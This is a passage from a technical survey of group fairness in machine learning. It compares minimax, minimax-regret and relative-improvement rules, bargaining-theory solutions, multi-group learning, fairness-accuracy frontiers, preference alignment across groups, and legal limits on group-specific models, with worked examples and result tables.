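Minimax regret selects $h_2$. The minimax rule selects $h_3$, which makes group 1 slightly worse off and cuts group 2's error by more than half. Agarwal and Zhang call this "arguably the right choice", which seems hard to dispute. Minimax regret goes wrong because it measures group 1 against the error of 0 achieved by $h_1$, a model that is useless for group 2. Both $h_2$ and $h_3$ have high regret for group 1 against that target, and the difference of 0.01 between them determines the choice. Agarwal and Zhang add that such extreme optima may come from overfitting, in which case the target isn't actually achievable.

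The example is somewhat weaker if the developer can mix models. Drawing $h_1$ 46% of the time and $h_3$ otherwise gives errors of 0.28 and 0.68, which is better for both groups than $h_2$. Minimax regret would select this mixture. The minimax rule would use $h_1$ only 10% of the time, for an error of 0.46 in both groups.

The remaining disagreement is moral. Under minimax regret, each group's error is 0.28 higher than under the model it would choose for itself. Members of group 2 can object that their error is more than twice group 1's, and that the existence of a perfect model for other people doesn't justify this. Members of group 1 can object to the minimax mixture because it raises their error by 0.46 above their best achievable error, but raises group 2's by only 0.06 above its own. Group 2's objection is about how many errors people suffer, while group 1's is about how much of their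 error the developer could have avoided. In the coin example, by contrast, most of group 2's error is unavoidable, and the minimax rule greatly increases group 1's error for little benefit to group 2.

### Tests with unequal noise

If minimax regret helps by removing unavoidable error from the comparison, it should help most when groups differ in unavoidable error. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) tests this by adding unequal amounts of measurement error to the groups in real data. On the original data, minimax regret, the minimax rule and ordinary training had similar worst excess errors, with ordinary training's slightly lower. As the groups' optimal errors diverged, the worst excess error rose much faster under the minimax rule than under the other methods.

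*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) introduces a faster method for minimising worst-group regret and reports a similar pattern for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On the original photographs, this method had slightly higher group regret than the minimax rule or Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm. When the noise differed between groups, it did better than the minimax rule and about as well as Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm, in roughly half the computing time.

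Researchers created the unequal noise in both of these experiments. In medicine, it arises naturally because doctors order different tests for different patients. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, treat patients with the same set of tests as a group. They prove that recording more tests for the same population can't raise the optimal loss if the model can ignore the extra tests. A patient with few tests may therefore remain hard to predict however long the model trains. They train one model to minimise the largest excess loss. The table compares it with REMIND, an existing method that minimises the largest loss. The loss is cross-entropy (log-loss).

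| Data | Largest excess loss, excess-loss method | Largest excess loss, REMIND |
|---|---|---|
| US health survey, cardiovascular disease | 0.280 | 0.282 |
| Same survey, features chosen so that group optima differ more | 0.278 | 0.299 |
| Four cardiology hospitals | 0.206 | 0.238 |
| Same hospitals, no features in common | 0.219 | 0.185 |
| Breast images, density | 0.240 | 2.339 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since the advantage appears when the optima move apart. The criterion can't explain all of the very large advantage in the last row. REMIND's largest raw loss on the breast images was also far higher, at 3.04 compared with 1.05, even though REMIND trains to minimise that loss. Within a single model class, no other rule can achieve a smaller largest raw loss than the minimax rule, so much of the difference must come from the models' design or their behaviour on new patients. REMIND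 also had slightly higher worst-group accuracy, at 64.2% compared with 62.2%.

The hospitals without common features show how minimax regret can fail. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, so its optimal loss was very uncertain. Konti and colleagues lower uncertain estimates as a precaution, which reduced the Swiss figure from 0.237 to 0.027. An estimate that is too low makes a group's excess loss look large, so training gives the group too much weight. They consider this a likely reason for the poor result. They conclude from further experiments that excess loss helps when the groups' optima differ and the developer can estimate them reliably.

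### The share of the possible improvement

Subtracting the optimum still treats a reduction of 0.01 as equally valuable in every group. Han and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when some groups have much more to gain from prediction than others. They start from a baseline predictor $f_0$, such as a constant that uses no information about anyone, and measure how far a model moves each group from the baseline towards its optimum:

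$$\rho_a(h) = \frac{\mathrm{err}_a(f_0) - \mathrm{err}_a(h)}{\mathrm{err}_a(f_0) - \mathrm{opt}_a}.$$

This is the model's relative improvement for group $a$. It is 100% if the group is at its optimum, zero if it does the same as under the baseline, and negative if it does worse. Han and colleagues' rule maximizes the smallest relative improvement of any group.

In the coin example, let the baseline be a prediction of 0. Its errors are 0.01 for group 1 and 0.50 for group 2. Since the optima are 0 and 0.25, group 1 has 0.01 to gain and group 2 has 0.25. The relative improvements are

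$$\rho_1 = 1 - \left(\frac{c-0.1}{0.1}\right)^2, \qquad \rho_2 = 1 - \left(\frac{c-0.5}{0.5}\right)^2.$$

Between 0.1 and 0.5, raising $c$ helps group 2 and hurts group 1, so the smaller of the two groups' shares of the gap closed is largest where the shares are equal. That happens when $10c - 1 = 1 - 2c$, or $c = 1/6$. Each group then closes five ninths of its gap, with an error of 0.004 for group 1 and 0.361 for group 2. Minimax regret, at $c=0.3$, gives group 1 an error of 0.04, which is four times its error under the baseline of no learning.

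Choosing a model by relative improvement can't raise any group's error above its baseline level if the baseline is itself one of the available models. The baseline's relative improvement is zero for every group, and the rule selects the model with the highest minimum, so that minimum is at least zero. A developer who wants only this guarantee could also get it by adding a limit to minimax regret. In the example, requiring group 1's error to be no more than 0.01 would give $c=0.2$. Group 1 would gain nothing, and group 2 would close 64% of its gap.

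### Fairness rules as bargains

Han and colleagues connect these rules to bargaining theory, which studies what agreement parties with conflicting interests should reach. Each group is a party whose utility is its negative error. The baseline is what the group gets if talks fail, and its optimum is the best it could get. Several fairness rules then match bargaining solutions that economists had already studied. The table applies them to the coin example, again with a baseline prediction of 0.

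| What the rule does | Bargaining solution | $c$ | Gap closed, group 1 | Gap closed, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises the largest error | Rawlsian | 0.50 | −1,500% | 100% |
| Minimises the largest excess error | Equal loss | 0.30 | −300% | 84% |
| Maximises the smallest relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.17 | 56% | 56% |
| Maximises the product of the groups' error reductions | Nash | 0.13 | 91% | 45% |
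| Maximises the smallest error reduction | Egalitarian | 0.10 | 100% | 36% |

None of these five predictions Pareto-dominates another, so Pareto domination can't determine which is best. The rules differ over what counts as an equal sacrifice or an equal gain. The egalitarian solution gives group 1 its largest possible reduction in error, because that reduction is at most 0.01 and so is always the smaller of the two groups' reductions.

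Bargaining theorists compare solutions by their axioms, which are general conditions that a solution should meet. With two groups, relative improvement is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following:

- Pareto optimality: no other available model dominates the chosen one.
- Symmetry: swapping the groups' names swaps their results and changes nothing else.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one group's errors by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change either group's relative improvement.
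- Individual monotonicity: if more models become available and the other group's optimum stays the same, a group's error does not rise.

The Nash solution satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth, so a richer model class can leave a group worse off. The egalitarian solution has a stronger form of monotonicity, under which a richer class never raises any group's error, but it is not scale invariant. Minimax regret has this stronger property only if the groups' optima stay fixed. Adding a constant to a group's errors does not change which model minimax regret selects, so the coin's randomness does not affect it, but multiplying those errors can.

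The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no rule can satisfy all four axioms when there are three or more groups. In that case, Han and colleagues use the lexicographic version of their rule, which satisfies the first three axioms and a weaker form of monotonicity. They don't claim that relative improvement is best in every setting, and suggest that developers choose a rule by deciding which axioms matter for their purpose.

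### Is scale invariance a virtue?

One good reason to want scale invariance is that random mistakes in the records rescale a group's errors. Take groups C and D again, where model $f$ has errors of 0.10 on C and 0.40 on D, and model $g$ has errors of 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose that random clerical mistakes reverse a quarter of D's recorded outcomes. A prediction that is right about a person now looks wrong a quarter of the time, and a wrong one looks right a quarter of the time. If $s$ is the share of reversed records, then

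$$\text{measured error} = s + (1-2s) \times \text{true error}.$$

On D, the errors of $f$ and $g$ therefore appear to be 0.45 and 0.35. The mistakes have raised both errors and halved the difference between them. The table shows how often each rule would use $f$, the model that is better for C. Relative improvement is measured against tossing a coin for each person, which has an error of 0.5 in both groups.

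| Rule | Use of $f$, accurate records | Use of $f$, D's records corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 25% | 0% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 67% |
| Relative improvement | 43% | 43% |

The higher errors make the minimax rule stop using $f$ altogether. Minimax regret errs in the opposite direction. It shifts towards C because D's excess errors look half as large as they are, so poor record-keeping raises D's true error from 0.30 to 0.33. Relative improvement gives the same answer with either set of records, because the corruption affects the numerator and denominator equally.

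But one group's errors can also be larger because they do more harm, and then scale invariance is a defect. Suppose that in the coin example a given squared error harms a member of group 1 four times as much as a member of group 2. When errors are weighted by harm, minimax regret moves from 0.30 to 0.23, closer to group 1's optimum. Relative improvement stays at one sixth, and would stay there even if the harm were a hundred times as great or fell mainly on group 2. A hospital or a court usually has some idea of whom its mistakes hurt more, so a rule that can't use this information suits it poorly. Scale invariance makes sense in bargaining theory because economists often assume that no one can compare one person's utility with another's.

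### Predicting income in North Dakota

Han and colleagues tested the rules on the 2018 American Community Survey, predicting the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes. Their main example uses a straight-line model with age as its only feature, for white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The baseline prediction is the average income for everyone. The best line for non-white workers reduced their error about ten times as much as the best line for white workers reduced theirs.

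| Rule | Gap closed, white workers | Gap closed, non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Han and colleagues present the first row as a failure because white workers get worse predictions than if the model ignored age. But the percentages don't show the size of the changes in error. If using age can lower white workers' error by at most 1 unit, it can lower non-white workers' error by at most about 10. Switching from minimax regret to relative improvement lowers white workers' error by about 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' error by about 2.5. The switch lowers average error only if white workers outnumber non-white workers by at least about two to one. It also makes predictions less accurate for the group the model helped most. Someone who cares about the total benefit of prediction, or about large errors, may well prefer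 the first row.

That case is extreme, but milder versions are common. Han and colleagues made 400 comparisons between groups, by sex and by race, in all 50 states, using four features one at a time. One group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 26% of them, and the two groups' potential gains were within about a quarter of each other in only 27%. In Hawaii, again using age, minimax regret closed 78% of the gap for white workers and 24% for non-white workers. In North Dakota, using education, it closed 58% of the gap for women but left men worse off than the baseline, at −28%.

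A developer would rarely predict income from a single feature. With all four features, white workers in North Dakota had about a third as much to gain as non-white workers, up from a tenth with one feature, and the groups in California had nearly the same amount to gain. Better features therefore reduced the conflict between the rules in these states but didn't remove it.

### How much depends on the baseline?

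Unlike the minimax rule and minimax regret, relative improvement needs a baseline, and in the coin example the choice of baseline can determine the result.

| Baseline prediction | Model chosen | Gap closed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 92% |

If the baseline is a constant strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, moving it in either direction would hurt one group, so the rule leaves it in place. The overall average, which Han and colleagues recommend as the usual baseline for regression, lies in this range. It is 0.30 if the groups are equally large and 0.14 if group 1 makes up 90% of the population. Relative improvement then returns the result of ordinary training, including its bias towards the larger group.

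Han and colleagues accept that the result depends on the baseline, and say that a different baseline defines a different bargaining problem. They advise against using as the baseline any predictor that already balances the groups' interests, because a group content with it has no reason to bargain. That rules out the overall average in the coin example. The average is more suitable when the model has useful features, since a model that uses them can usually improve on a constant prediction for every group. But the average still depends on the groups' sizes, so the rule may too.

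They also allow an existing model with fewer features as the baseline. This may suit a company that has promised not to make its service worse for anyone. This baseline is harder to defend if the existing model was unfair, because the guarantee then preserves any advantage it gave one group. If the ordinary model $f$ were the baseline for C and D, group C would already be at its optimum, so it would have no gap to close and its relative improvement would be zero divided by zero.

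The baseline of 0.09 shows a related weakness. It is almost ideal for group 1, whose error is only 0.0001. Because the rule protects that group's tiny possible gain, it moves the prediction barely above 0.1. Group 2's error falls only from 0.418 to 0.402, although a prediction of 0.3 would have reduced it to 0.290. A group with almost nothing to gain can thus block large gains for another group. Such small gaps are also hard to measure, and Han and colleagues' bound on the effect of limited data grows in inverse proportion to the smallest gap.

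### Language models and different preferences

Developers of language models face a similar choice. To train a model to give answers that people like, they show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. If groups have different preferences, a model trained on everyone's choices together may suit some groups badly. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, applies the minimax rule by minimising the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own optimum.

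They instead compare each group with its own optimum. The benchmark is the single lottery over responses, or set of probabilities, that would give the group's members the highest average utility if they all received responses drawn from it. A group's distortion is the utility of this benchmark divided by the utility the group gets, so a distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of what the benchmark offers. Distortion is therefore the reciprocal of relative improvement when the baseline is zero utility.

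Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, uses the available information about a user's groups to vary the probabilities from user to user. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the second set of ratings by playing 16 personas. Each method received only one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group.

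| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, the worst-served group would have done better with a random choice than with either method that learned from the whole population. Those methods raised average utility but lowered utility for several groups. Random choice did badly for the answers, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

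The experiments give stronger evidence for the value of knowing a user's groups than for the value of judging groups by their own optima, because none of the compared methods used the minimax rule. Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average, which makes group information more useful.

A common training method generates several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead proposes scoring each response relative to past rewards for users with similar preferences, so that the majority's tastes don't set the standard for everyone. Like relative improvement, this uses a separate scale for each group. But the scale is based on the rewards a group has received so far rather than the best rewards it could receive, so the model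 would be held to a low standard for a group it has always served badly.

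## When can one model bring every group to its optimum?

A model that brings every group to its optimum satisfies minimax fairness, minimax regret and relative improvement, so these three rules disagree only when the groups need different models. Whether such a model exists depends mostly on what the features reveal about people's groups and how flexible the model class is.

### A group's own minimum and the mismatch

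A group's squared error is its own minimum plus the cost of sharing a score with other groups. For members of group $a$ who have features $x$ and get the score $s(x)$, the average squared error is

$$\eta_a(x)\,(1-\eta_a(x)) + (\eta_a(x)-s(x))^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the outcome, which no score can change. The second is the mismatch between the score used and the group's own best score, $\eta_a(x)$.

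A theorem by Martinez and colleagues gives the best shared score. If a developer puts weight $w_a$ on group $a$'s error, the score with the lowest weighted total is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_a w_a\,P(x \mid a)\,\eta_a(x)}{\sum_a w_a\,P(x \mid a)}.$$

This is an average of the groups' own best scores at $x$, and a group counts for more where its members are more common. Ordinary training corresponds to weighting the groups by their population shares, and minimax training to some other set of weights. The theorem has the same form for log-loss, except that the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

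The mismatch disappears in two cases. If group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond the features, every group has the same probability of the outcome at each $x$, so the average equals that probability. If the features determine the group, only one group has members at each $x$, so the average is that group's own best score. In both cases every group reaches its minimum whatever the weights, so minimax training brings no improvement.

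Groups A and B fit neither case, because their chances at $x=0$ are 0.1 and 0.3 and $x$ does not reveal the group. Suppose the groups are equally large and the developer adds a second feature, such as language spoken at home, that correctly indicates the group for a share $r$ of people and gives no other information about the outcome. The mismatch is then $0.04\,r(1-r)$ in each group.

| Second feature matches the group | Mismatch | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
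|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.2200 |
| 90% of the time | 0.0036 | 0.0936 | 0.2136 |
| Always | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 |

In the last row both groups are at their minimum, and B's error is still more than twice A's.

One model can be optimal for every group in more cases when it makes yes/no predictions than when it gives scores. Predicting the less likely answer at $x$ raises group $a$'s error there by $|1-2\eta_a(x)|$, but a shared rule has to do this to some group only where the groups' chances lie on opposite sides of one half, which never happens for A and B.

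### When ordinary training is enough

With a limited model class, revealing the group may not help, because the class may contain no model that treats the groups differently. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, state two conditions under which ordinary training brings every group to its optimum:

- Recoverable groups: the class contains a function that works out each person's group from the features.
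- An expressive class: for any two models $f$ and $g$ in the class and any yes/no rule $h$ in it, the class also contains the model that uses $f$ where $h$ says yes and $g$ elsewhere.

Unlike linear models, decision trees of unlimited depth meet the second condition, because a tree can first split on $h$ and then use a different subtree on each side.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produced a model that left some group's error above its optimum. The developer could use that group's own best model for its members and keep the original model for everyone else. By the two conditions, this combined model is in the class. It makes fewer mistakes on one group and the same number on the others, so its overall error is lower. That is impossible, because ordinary training found the lowest overall error in the class.

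Groups C and D show what the second condition adds. With only the models $f$ and $g$ available, ordinary training picks $f$, which has errors of 0.10 on C and 0.40 on D. If the class also contains a model that uses $f$ for C and $g$ for D, ordinary training picks that model without any instruction to protect D, because it lowers the overall error from 0.16 to 0.12. Its errors are 0.10 on C and 0.20 on D.

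The theorem can apply even when the groups are not perfectly recoverable. If a rule in the class picks out, say, 70% of a group's members and nobody else, ordinary training does as well on those members as the group's own best model, but the theorem doesn't cover the other 30%.

All of this concerns errors on the training data. A very flexible model can memorise those data, so that every group's training error is close to zero and the theorem holds trivially. Such a model may still predict badly for new people. The theorem also requires training to find the true minimum, which is rarely certain for neural networks.

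### Comparisons with minimax training

Singh and colleagues wanted to explain earlier findings that methods designed to protect the worst-off group did no better for it than ordinary training. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner and colleagues, 2022) compared models on eight tabular datasets and found that tree-based models with ordinary training did at least as well for the worst-off group as these methods. The protective methods all used neural networks, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the training rule from that of the model type. Singh and colleagues also cite studies by Pfohl and colleagues (2022) and Zong and colleagues (2023), which found that minimax methods did not outperform ordinary training when both used neural networks.

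Their own experiments hold the model type fixed within each comparison. On 36 tabular datasets, they trained five types of model both ordinarily and with Diana and colleagues' minimax algorithm, including each person's group among the features. They then tested, on people not in the training data, whether the worst-off group did less than 0.01 worse under ordinary training than under minimax training, averaged over datasets. A small p-value in the table is evidence that the gap was below 0.01.

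| Model type | p-value, accuracy | p-value, log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| Linear support vector classifier | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | below 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Neural network | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Minimax training had no worthwhile advantage in accuracy for any model type, though the theorem gives no reason to expect this of linear models. Only the log-loss result for logistic regression looks like the predicted failure of an inexpressive class. A separate test with shallower decision trees is inconclusive because the evidence was strongest at depth 4, weaker at depth 8 and absent at depth 2.

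Ordinary training may have done well partly because the minimax training was poor. Some of the minimax neural networks had very low accuracy, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge for neural networks. Also, two thirds of the 36 datasets come from one American census survey in four states, but the statistical test treats all 36 as independent.

Martinez and colleagues' earlier results point to where minimax training does matter. They left the group out of the features.

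| Task | Groups | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | Sex | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Income, logistic regression | Sex and ethnicity | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Deaths in intensive care, neural network | Age, ethnicity and survival | 19.0% | 72.6% |

The large gain comes from including the outcome in the definition of the groups. A model that predicts "survives" for everybody makes no errors on survivors, and one that predicts "dies" for everybody makes none on those who died, so each group's minimum error is zero and its whole error is mismatch. The features can't identify these groups, because features that did would predict every death. The same holds whenever a developer cares about false positives and false negatives separately, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Singh and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to rely on ordinary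 training in that dispute.

Ordinary training can also fail when the population changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on census income records with a shift in the education attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with Group DRO, a widely used form of minimax training. This result does not contradict that of Singh and colleagues, who assume that the training data represent the people the model will later be used on.

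*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that minimax training left smaller disparities than uniform sampling on six measures of unfairness. This is weaker evidence for minimax training than it seems, because a disparity can shrink without any gain for the worst-off group.

### Groups that overlap

People belong to many groups at once. Singh and colleagues suggest treating each combination, such as Black women, as a group of its own. But ten yes/no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations, and many of them will contain hardly anybody. Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona formalised, keeps the overlapping groups and requires a single predictor $f$ with

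$$\mathrm{err}_g(f) \le \min_{h \in H} \mathrm{err}_g(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

No group's excess error may exceed $\varepsilon$. If groups don't overlap and the features identify each person's group, the developer can use each group's best model for its members. When groups overlap, two of these models may give different predictions for the same person.

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to 900 patients. One group is everyone over 65, and the other is everyone at a certain clinic. The class contains only two models, one that always predicts positive and one that always predicts negative.

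| Patients | Number | Positive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65, other clinics | 300 | 150 |
| Over 65, this clinic | 300 | 200 |
| Younger, this clinic | 300 | 0 |

The best constant answer for the older patients is "positive", which makes 250 mistakes out of 600 in that group but 400 out of 600 at the clinic. The best constant answer for the clinic is "negative", which makes 200 mistakes there but 350 among the older patients. So no model in the class meets the requirement for a small $\varepsilon$.

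A model outside the class can match or beat the class's best result for each group. Predicting "positive" for everyone over 65 and "negative" for everyone else makes 250 mistakes among older patients, which matches their optimum, and 100 at the clinic, half as many as the clinic's best constant answer. For this reason, multi-group learning allows the predictor to lie outside the original class and uses the class only to set the standard for each group.

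In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu (2021) build such predictors as decision lists. The developer starts with one model for everybody and looks for a group on which another model in the class does noticeably better. If there is one, the developer adds a rule at the top of the list, "for this group, use that model", and searches again. In the example, the list starts with "negative" for everybody, which makes 350 mistakes overall. After the first search, the developer adds "positive for anyone over 65", and the second search finds nothing to improve. The process must end because every new rule lowers the overall error by at least a fixed amount.

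The list is easy to read but needs a lot of data. Its guaranteed excess error shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Tosh and Hsu also give a more complicated, randomised predictor that needs only four times as much, the same rate as training on a single group known in advance.

#### Which errors allow this guarantee?

Rothblum and Yona identified the measures of error for which a multi-group predictor always exists, whatever the groups and the class. Under a mild assumption, these are the measures for which the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and chance of a positive outcome. They include the error rate, squared error and calibration, although calibration isn't an average of individual losses.

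If error is measured as the average of the false positive and false negative rates, one model may be unable to bring every group to its optimum. In a group with base rate $p$, flagging a person whose chance of being positive is $\eta$ adds expected error proportional to $(1-\eta)/(1-p)$, and not flagging them adds $\eta/p$ on the same scale. Flagging is therefore best exactly when $\eta > p$. Suppose someone with a chance of 0.4 belongs to two groups, with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Flagging them lowers the first group's error but raises the second's, so no model can minimize both, even if its developer knows every person's chance exactly.

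#### How much data does it take?

In October 2026, Okoroafor settled how many examples multi-group learning needs in general, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{d_G + d_H}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $d_H$ is the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of people for whom its models can produce every possible combination of positive and negative labels, and $d_G$ is the same measure for the collection of groups. In general, no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples, even with unlimited computing. Earlier methods that achieved this rate stored a weight for every pair of group and model, which is impossible for large classes. Okoroafor's algorithm uses only repeated calls to a training routine.

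That routine must find the best combination of a group and a model, which is sometimes very hard even when finding the best group or the best model alone is easy. The routine is unnecessary if each person belongs to at most $k$ groups and the developer can list them. Standard weighted training on the model class is then enough, and $\log k$ replaces $d_G$. If groups are defined by any combination of ten attributes, each person belongs to 1,024 groups, but $\log k$ is only about 7.

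These counts use excess error weighted by group size. Guaranteeing the same unweighted excess error within a group that makes up 5% of the population raises the general bound by a factor of 400 and the bound for listed groups by a factor of 20. The bounds therefore depend heavily on how small a group is, but very little on the number of groups.

If the class contains a perfect model for each group, the number of examples needed for learning grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ardeshir and colleagues extend this result to infinite collections of groups. They also prove that finding one predictor that agrees with a suitable model on every group can be intractable, and suggest training a model for each group and combining the models' predictions.

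### When the groups' optima conflict

If the groups need different predictions and the model cannot tell them apart, the developer has to trade off their errors. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, describe the reasonable choices for two groups. They count one model as better than another if neither group's error is larger, the gap between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of models for which no better model exists. Each is the best choice for someone who gives some particular weight to accuracy and to equality.

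The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower error at each group's optimum. Inputs are group-balanced if each group does better than the other under its own best model. They are group-skewed if the same group does better under both. (When one model is best for both groups and their errors differ, the inputs are skewed too.)

| Groups | Errors under the first group's best model | Errors under the second group's best model | Inputs |
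|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.20 | Balanced |
| A and B | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.10 and 0.30 | Skewed towards A |
| Groups 1 and 2 in the coin example | 0 and 0.41 | 0.16 and 0.25 | Skewed towards group 1 |

With balanced inputs, the frontier contains only undominated models. For C and D, it consists of the mixtures of $f$ and $g$, including one that gives both groups an error of 0.25. Raising both groups' errors is a mistake here, however much one values equality, because that mixture already makes the errors equal.

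With skewed inputs, the frontier also has a stretch where both errors rise as the gap between them narrows. For A and B, a developer who can't see group membership can move from errors of 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.30 and 0.40, then to 0.50 for both. This levels down both groups, and only someone who values equality for its own sake could want it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31% of subjects had such preferences, but they take no position on whether those preferences are right. Parfit's objection therefore still needs a separate answer.

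Whether inputs are skewed depends on both parts of the groups' errors, noise and mismatch. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) prove that, for a linear model with squared error, inputs are balanced if the difference between the groups' minimum errors is no larger than the more predictable group's mismatch under the other group's best model. In the coin example, the minimum errors differ by 0.25, but predicting 0.5 adds only 0.16 to group 1's error, so the inputs are skewed.

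### Aiming at the frontier with limited data

Liang and colleagues assume that the developer knows the whole population, whereas Fallah and colleagues ask how close a developer with a limited sample can get to a chosen point on the frontier. They find that estimation mistakes that barely change the total error can still move a lot of it from one group to the other.

A case with one feature shows how. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 per unit of the feature in one group and by 3 in the other, and the developer wants to weight the groups equally. If the feature has the same average square in both groups, say 1, the best shared slope is 2, and each group has an excess squared error of 1. Now suppose the developer knows both slopes exactly but has a sample in which the second group's average square comes out as 1.5. The estimated slope is

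$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 3}{1 + 1.5} = 2.2.$$

The first group's excess error rises to 1.44 and the second's falls to 0.64. Their average is 1.04, 4% above the minimum, so a developer who tracked only the average would hardly notice the change.

This mistake grows with the difference between the groups' best models and adds to the usual uncertainty about each group's slope. A developer can avoid it by learning the distribution of the features from another source. A lender, for example, may know the characteristics of all its applicants but the repayment record of only a few. Fallah and colleagues also bound the distance between the estimated and the true errors along the whole frontier, and this distance shrinks with the square roots of the groups' sample sizes. Someone comparing several compromises between two groups therefore needs enough data on both.

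### Separate models and the law

The simplest way to end a conflict between groups is to use group membership in prediction, either as a feature of a single model or by training a separate model for each group. The two approaches are equivalent if the model class is rich enough, but Martinez and colleagues prefer a single model because it can learn from everyone's data where the groups are alike. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a single model with group membership as a feature was on average less than 0.01 worse for the worst-off group than separate models, for every model type and on both measures. Separate models therefore seem to add little when group membership is already a feature.

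American law often prevents the use of different models for different groups. Fallah and colleagues explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lending decisions based on protected attributes such as race or sex, and that lawyers commonly read it as ruling out group-specific models. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages such models in hiring. In medicine, some practitioners want to remove race from prediction tools even though they accept that including it improves predictions for both groups.

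Liang and colleagues study the effect of such a ban when a regulator controls the inputs and someone else, such as a hospital, builds the most accurate model from them. The regulator can remove an input or blur it, for instance by adding noise. They prove that banning group membership as an input makes every regulator worse off, including one who cares mainly about equality, if and only if the other inputs are balanced.

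Groups C and D fit that condition. If the model can't use group membership, the lowest equal error it can achieve for them is 0.25. If it can, the errors can be 0.10 for C and 0.20 for D, and a regulator who insisted on equality could get 0.20 for both by making C's predictions worse. For A and B, whose inputs are skewed, a regulator who cares only about the accuracy of yes/no predictions can ban the use of group membership without reducing that accuracy, because "predict $x$" is already best for both groups.

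Banning a model from using group membership can also change what should happen to other inputs. When the model may use group membership, removing any other useful input makes every regulator worse off, because blurring that input for some people is a better option. Under a ban, removing an input can be the best choice for some regulators. Liang and colleagues apply this to test scores in American university admissions, where the Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard ended the use of race. Test scores predict college grades better for students from high-income families than for others, so a university that can't adjust for this might reasonably drop the scores.

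These results rank policies only by the errors they lead to. The frontier doesn't account for the objection that judging people by their race is wrong whatever the effect on errors. But leaving the group out of the data may not satisfy someone with that objection either. Liang and colleagues cite research in which people's purchases revealed their gender almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues' theorem implies that a flexible model with such features will in effect apply a different rule to each group if that lowers its overall error, even when group membership isn't an input.

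## When do unequal optimal errors call for better data?

Even when a model brings every group to its lowest achievable error, one group's error may be three times another's, as with groups A and B. Retraining can't change that, and equalising the errors would only harm A. But the lowest achievable error depends on which features the developer records and how accurately, so better data can lower it. Which data to collect depends on why the group's error is high.

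### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts that need different remedies. The split is simplest for squared error. A score $s(x)$ depends on who happened to be in the training set. Averaged over all the training sets of the same size that the developer might have drawn, its squared error for members of group $a$ with features $x$ is

$$\underbrace{\eta_a(x)(1-\eta_a(x))}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\eta_a(x)-\bar s(x))^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(s(x))}_{\text{variance}},$$

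where $\bar s(x)$ is the average score at $x$. Noise is the group's Bayes-optimal error. Bias arises when the model class is too simple for the group, or when a shared model compromises between groups. Variance measures how much the score changes from one training set to the next, and it is often larger for a group with few examples.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A richer model predicts the group better | A richer model class |
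| Variance | Retraining on another sample changes the predictions | More examples |
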